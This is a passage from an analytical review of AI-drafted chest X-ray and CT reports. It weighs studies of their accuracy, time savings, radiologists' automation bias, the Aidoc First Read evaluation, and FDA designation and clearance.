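Huang and colleagues also tested the drafts as an alarm for unexpected pneumothorax. A program searched the draft text for cases that needed urgent attention, but it ran in the background and alerted nobody. It flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and 56 of those showed a pneumothorax according to the radiologists' final reports. The researchers later identified 33 cases that the program should have flagged, and it had flagged 24 of them. Its flags were ready after a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large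 pneumothorax had gone home from the emergency department because a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

In the nine cases the program missed, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists had called eight of these small, suspected or uncertain. The count includes only pneumothoraces that a radiologist eventually reported, so it excludes any that both the draft and the radiologist missed.

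### Drafts compared with radiologists' own reports

In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of radiologists to compare reports by Google's generator, Flamingo-CXR, with the original radiologists' reports. For intensive-care X-rays, at least half of the panel rated the generated report as good as or better than the original in 56.1% of cases. The share was 77.7% for X-rays of outpatients and other inpatients, and 94% for the X-rays in this second group that showed no relevant abnormality.

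Errors were common in both kinds of report. The table covers the X-rays from outside intensive care.

| Reports with a clinically significant error | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both reports | 24.8% |
| Flamingo-CXR's report only | 22.8% |
| Radiologist's report only | 14.0% |
| Neither report | 38.4% |

Overall, 47.6% of Flamingo-CXR's reports and 38.8% of the radiologists' reports had a significant error. These rates are far higher than a hospital would see in daily work, partly because the sample contained so much disease. According to the preprint, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), 200 of the 250 cases from outside intensive care were abnormal.

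If the errors in the two reports were unrelated, both reports would contain errors in about 18% of cases, but both did in 24.8%. Radiologists may therefore be more likely to err on X-rays that the generator also gets wrong, which would make them less reliable reviewers when the draft is wrong. The overlap could also come from the panel, since a strict judge would find fault with both reports.

In a further test, radiologists revised Flamingo-CXR's drafts, and two others compared each result with the original report. According to the preprint, at least one of the two rated the edited draft as equal or better in 80% of the Indian hospital cases and 66% of the intensive-care cases. This standard is lenient because it requires only one favourable vote out of two. If the two judges voted independently, the 66% result would mean that each rated the edited draft as equal or better only 42% of the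 time. If they always agreed, each would have done so 66% of the time. The true rate is probably in between, so the radiologists may well have preferred the original intensive-care reports overall.

Huang and colleagues interpret the result that way and attribute it partly to differences in clinical practice. The intensive-care X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, so the reports follow the conventions of a Boston hospital, but the preprint's 16 judges worked in India. A judge might mark down a correct report for omitting something that local practice requires.

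A newer generator, MAIRA-X, came closer to matching radiologists' reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found at least one faulty sentence in 12.3% of MAIRA-X's reports and 11.0% of the original ones. They found several omissions in 1.3% of the generated reports and 0.8% of the originals. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so MAIRA-X may be as accurate as the original reports or somewhat worse. Though rare, the omissions deserve attention because a radiologist editing a draft may notice a missing sentence less easily than a false one.

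### How much time drafts save

Estimates of how much time AI drafts save differ widely. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which drafts cut the reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. In the announcement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai reports a 49% reduction in a pilot study of its own drafting software. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026) tested a program that suggests parts of the report while the radiologist writes. Three radiologists each reported the same 50 X-rays with and without it.

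| Test | Reduction in time |
|---|---|
| Suggestions during writing, 50 X-rays | 7.8% |
| Daily use at Northwestern | 15.5% |
| Study in the systematic review | 42% |
| Harrison.ai's pilot study | 49% |

The two largest reductions come from work with ties to a developer. Harrison.ai reported one itself, and the corresponding author of the other study, which is in the systematic review, worked for the company that made the model. The tests also timed different tasks. Northwestern measured documentation, which took about three minutes per X-ray without a draft, over five times the reading time measured in the systematic review's study. A saving of 14 seconds is 42% of that reading time but would be only 8% of Northwestern's documentation time.

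The 7.8% saving in writing time could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the 18.3% saving for complex reports was statistically significant. Radiologists who accepted many suggestions saved up to 27%, and the quality of the reports stayed about the same.

This link between speed and acceptance is a reason for caution, because radiologists save the most time by leaving the suggested text unchanged, which is safe only when the text is correct. A hospital that judged its radiologists by speed would encourage them to accept more of the suggested text. With 50 X-rays and three readers, the study could easily miss a small loss of accuracy.

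Drafts can also improve reports, especially those of less experienced doctors. In the prospective trial *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray independently. One could edit a draft from the generator Janus-Pro-CXR, and the other worked without one. Reports that began as drafts had an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for the others. The average scores for agreement with the reviewer's interpretation were 4.30 and 4.14.

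Both reports describe the same X-ray, so an easier set of cases can't explain the difference, as it could in the Northwestern trial. The quality scores also varied less with drafts (a standard deviation of 0.50 against 0.80), possibly because the drafts mainly prevented very poor reports. A senior radiologist then corrected every report before the hospital used it, so the trial supports drafts as an aid to supervised juniors rather than to a radiologist checking a draft alone.

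### Experiments with wrong suggestions

A radiologist's review of every report, which defenders of drafting software often cite, makes a draft's errors harmless only if the radiologist notices them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated suggestions and disregard evidence against them, and researchers first described it in aviation.

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

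| Readers | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Some wrong ratings may not have copied the suggestion, but the drop in accuracy of 37 to 60 percentage points is a rough measure of its influence.

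The percentages would not apply directly to draft reports. The readers judged a single category, whereas a draft contains many statements, some of them easy to check. A hospital would also not tolerate errors in 12 of 40 cases for such a simple judgment. Rarer errors would do less harm in total but could make readers less watchful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text increases automation bias, but none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

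Readers also defer to advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice on chest X-rays, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate under either label. A trainee's draft may therefore mislead a senior radiologist much as a generated one might, and hospitals have long accepted that risk with trainees.

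Warnings don't seem to stop clinicians from following incorrect AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians, including experts, followed such advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment, found a smaller effect. Participants first interpreted X-ray images without AI, then saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas that most influenced that verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

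These numbers separate two claims that are easy to confuse, that review makes errors harmless and that AI help is worth having despite its errors. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, raises accuracy by $g$ when right and lowers it by $l$ when wrong, the average change is

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,l$$

which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds $l/(g+l)$. For all participants together, that threshold is 26%, and for students it is 42%. Most useful systems are right more often than that. The wrong suggestions did real harm, but the participants still gained on average.

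However, an average over all cases can hide a loss in the most important ones. The students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall but fell by 3.4 points on images that showed disease. The formula also gives equal weight to a false alarm and a missed cancer.

### Fabricated findings and missed findings

Missed findings probably survive editing more often than fabricated ones, because a radiologist can check a stated finding against the image but will notice an omission only by searching the whole image as if there were no draft. The evidence suggests this too, though it comes mostly from older detection software rather than draft reports.

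Detection software of that kind marks suspicious places on an image. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites research in which the software's wrong prompts led readers to miss cancers that they had correctly identified without help. In a study by Povyakalo and colleagues, the software's effect differed with the readers' skill, which an average over all readers would not have shown. Sensitivity (the share of cancers found) rose by 0.016 among the readers worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but fell by 0.145 among the six best.

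The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where the most experienced readers were least swayed by wrong suggestions. One possible explanation is that when software overlooks a cancer, skilled readers' accuracy suffers more because they would have found it on their own. Experience also differs from skill, and the two experiments used different kinds of advice.

The systematic review describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI assistance cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving came from X-rays on which the AI had found nothing, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. For X-rays with AI findings, the time hardly changed (18.4 and 18.6 seconds). Radiologists therefore spent less time on the X-rays where any abnormality would have been one the AI missed. Most of these X-rays were probably normal, so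 the shorter readings may have done no harm, but reading times alone can't confirm that.

Few chest X-ray experiments have planted both false alarms and misses in AI results. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists decide whether each of 90 patients needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists read the same X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with made-up AI results, 12 of which were wrong (eight false alarms and four misses).

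That gives only 24 readings with a planted miss in each session. If readers accepted half of the misses, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, and larger in practice because all 24 readings involve the same four X-rays. Comparing the two kinds of error reliably would require many more planted misses, and for draft reports, the misses would need to be planted in the text.

Drafts can also prevent misses. Harrison.ai tested its software on 14 findings that require action and reports that its drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The net effect depends on how many other findings the drafts leave out and how often radiologists notice the omissions.

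Suppose 100 X-rays each show one finding, and a radiologist working alone would miss ten of them. If the drafts contain 63% of those ten and the radiologist accepts every correct addition, the drafts prevent 6.3 misses. Suppose the drafts also omit 20% of the other 90 findings, which is 18. If the radiologist overlooks more than 35% of these 18 because of the draft, the drafts cause more misses than they prevent. Apart from the 63%, the numbers in this example are invented, but the 35% threshold is close to the 37-point drop among the most experienced mammogram readers. It would be unwise to assume that radiologists' review will keep the rate of overlooked findings below that threshold.

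### The First Read evaluation

The largest comparison so far evaluated First Read, report-drafting software from Aidoc. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes the results, which Aidoc released on November 30, 2026. The study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases and compared finished reports that had involved First Read with reports that radiologists had written without it. Independent specialists rated the reports without knowing which had involved First Read, using a scale adapted from RADPEER, a standard peer-review system in radiology.

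| | Without First Read | With First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with report | 93.9% | 96.2% | – |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with report | 94.5% | 97.0% | – |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |

For chest X-rays, the 31% reduction is 1.5 percentage points, or one fewer significant discrepancy in every 67 reports. That would still be valuable in a hospital that reads hundreds of X-rays a day.

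The result doesn't contradict the Northwestern trial, which found no change in accuracy. A study needs about 2,700 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.8% to 3.3%, but Northwestern's reviewers rated 200 chest reports in each group.

In the First Read evaluation, chance is therefore less of a concern than how the cases were divided between the two groups. Random assignment would support Aidoc's interpretation that the software improved the radiologists' performance. But if radiologists chose when to use it, or if only some of them had access, the groups could differ in the difficulty of the cases or the skill of the radiologists.

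For example, suppose that significant discrepancies occur in 8% of abnormal X-rays and 2% of normal ones, whether or not anyone uses First Read. If 47% of the X-rays in the group without First Read were abnormal, but only 22% in the group with it, the rates would be 4.8% and 3.3%, as reported. An imbalance that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the effect.

Blinding the reviewers was a clear strength because they couldn't favour reports for involving AI. But peer reviewers can miss findings too, and one who reads a confident report while looking at the image may overlook the same abnormality as the report's author. A stricter test would have reviewers interpret the image before seeing any report, or compare the reports with later evidence such as a CT scan.

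Aidoc calls the study preliminary and, as the maker of First Read, has an interest in the result. The study is encouraging evidence about finished reports, which few other studies have examined on this scale. However, it measures the combined effect of correct and incorrect drafts, so it cannot show how often radiologists accepted the incorrect ones.

### Designation and clearance

First Read is still investigational. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given First Read Breakthrough Device Designation. Harrison.ai announced the same designation in November for its drafting software, which uses the current image together with earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history.

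The designation is for devices that could significantly improve the diagnosis or treatment of severe disease. It gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and priority when the agency reviews its application. It does not permit the company to sell the device, and the FDA grants it before deciding whether the device is safe and effective. According to Harrison.ai, only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorization. Some of the rest are still in development, but a designation is weak evidence that a product will reach hospitals. Harrison.ai has obtained clearance for two of its four designated devices.

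According to Aidoc's announcement, the FDA's designation for First Read also covers only four life-threatening findings, although the software is to draft text on more than 100 (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*).

DeepHealth's Chest XRay, by contrast, received 510(k) clearance in September 2026, so the company can sell it in the United States. To get this clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) lists the four categories of abnormality that Chest XRay detects and locates: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum and hila (the roots of the lungs), and abnormalities of the pleural space, such as pneumothorax. The software supplements the radiologist's own reading, according to Hall's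 *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026).

Like Aidoc and Harrison.ai, DeepHealth built its tool on a foundation model, a large network trained broadly on chest X-rays. A version with the European CE mark uses the same model and analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. Unlike the two investigational products, DeepHealth's cleared product marks places on an image, and the radiologist still writes the report.

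Both drafting companies leave the final decision to the radiologist. Harrison.ai emphasizes that the radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report, and Aidoc promises to preserve "clinician oversight and final approval". Aidoc also names automation bias as a known risk and acknowledges that every sentence of a report has legal weight. A radiologist who signs a report is answerable for the sentences that software wrote, including any errors the radiologist missed. If a draft makes some errors harder to notice, it would be unreasonable to blame only the radiologist for them.

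### Why free text is harder to validate

A tool with a fixed list of outputs is straightforward to test. For each of DeepHealth's four categories, experts can mark whether and where a test image shows an abnormality. The developer then calculates how many of these abnormalities the tool found and how often it raised a false alarm. A regulator can set a minimum standard for each category.

Testing drafts that cover more than 100 findings takes far more cases. If a generator detects 90% of cases of a particular finding, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 X-rays that show the finding. If the finding occurs in one X-ray out of 200, an unselected sample would need about 28,000 X-rays to include that many. Developers can deliberately collect positive cases, but the resulting sample doesn't show how often the software raises false alarms in ordinary use.

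Nearly 100,000 X-rays at Northwestern contained only 33 relevant cases for the pneumothorax alarm, so few that its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. Measuring the detection rate for every finding in a draft report would be a very large undertaking, and some of the rarest findings are among the most dangerous to miss.

A report can also detect a finding but misstate its location, severity, certainty or change over time. Each type of error needs its own definition and limit, and the limit should depend on the error's consequences.

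There is also no single correct report to compare with. Tanno and colleagues point out that what a report should contain varies with the region, the approach to standardization, and whether the patient is in an emergency department or at a routine check-up. At Northwestern, reviewers agreed unanimously on the clinical accuracy of only 61% of the reports they rated. A regulator could limit the problem by thoroughly testing a few critical findings, much as the designation for First Read covers only four. But the radiologist would still receive sentences about all the other findings, and the wording would not show which statements had passed a strict test.

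Testing the draft alone would also leave out the radiologist who edits and signs it. Two generators with the same error rate could produce different numbers of errors in signed reports if one mostly fabricated findings and the other mostly missed them. A realistic trial would therefore give radiologists drafts containing known errors of both kinds, have them edit under normal time pressure, and count the errors that remain in the signed reports.
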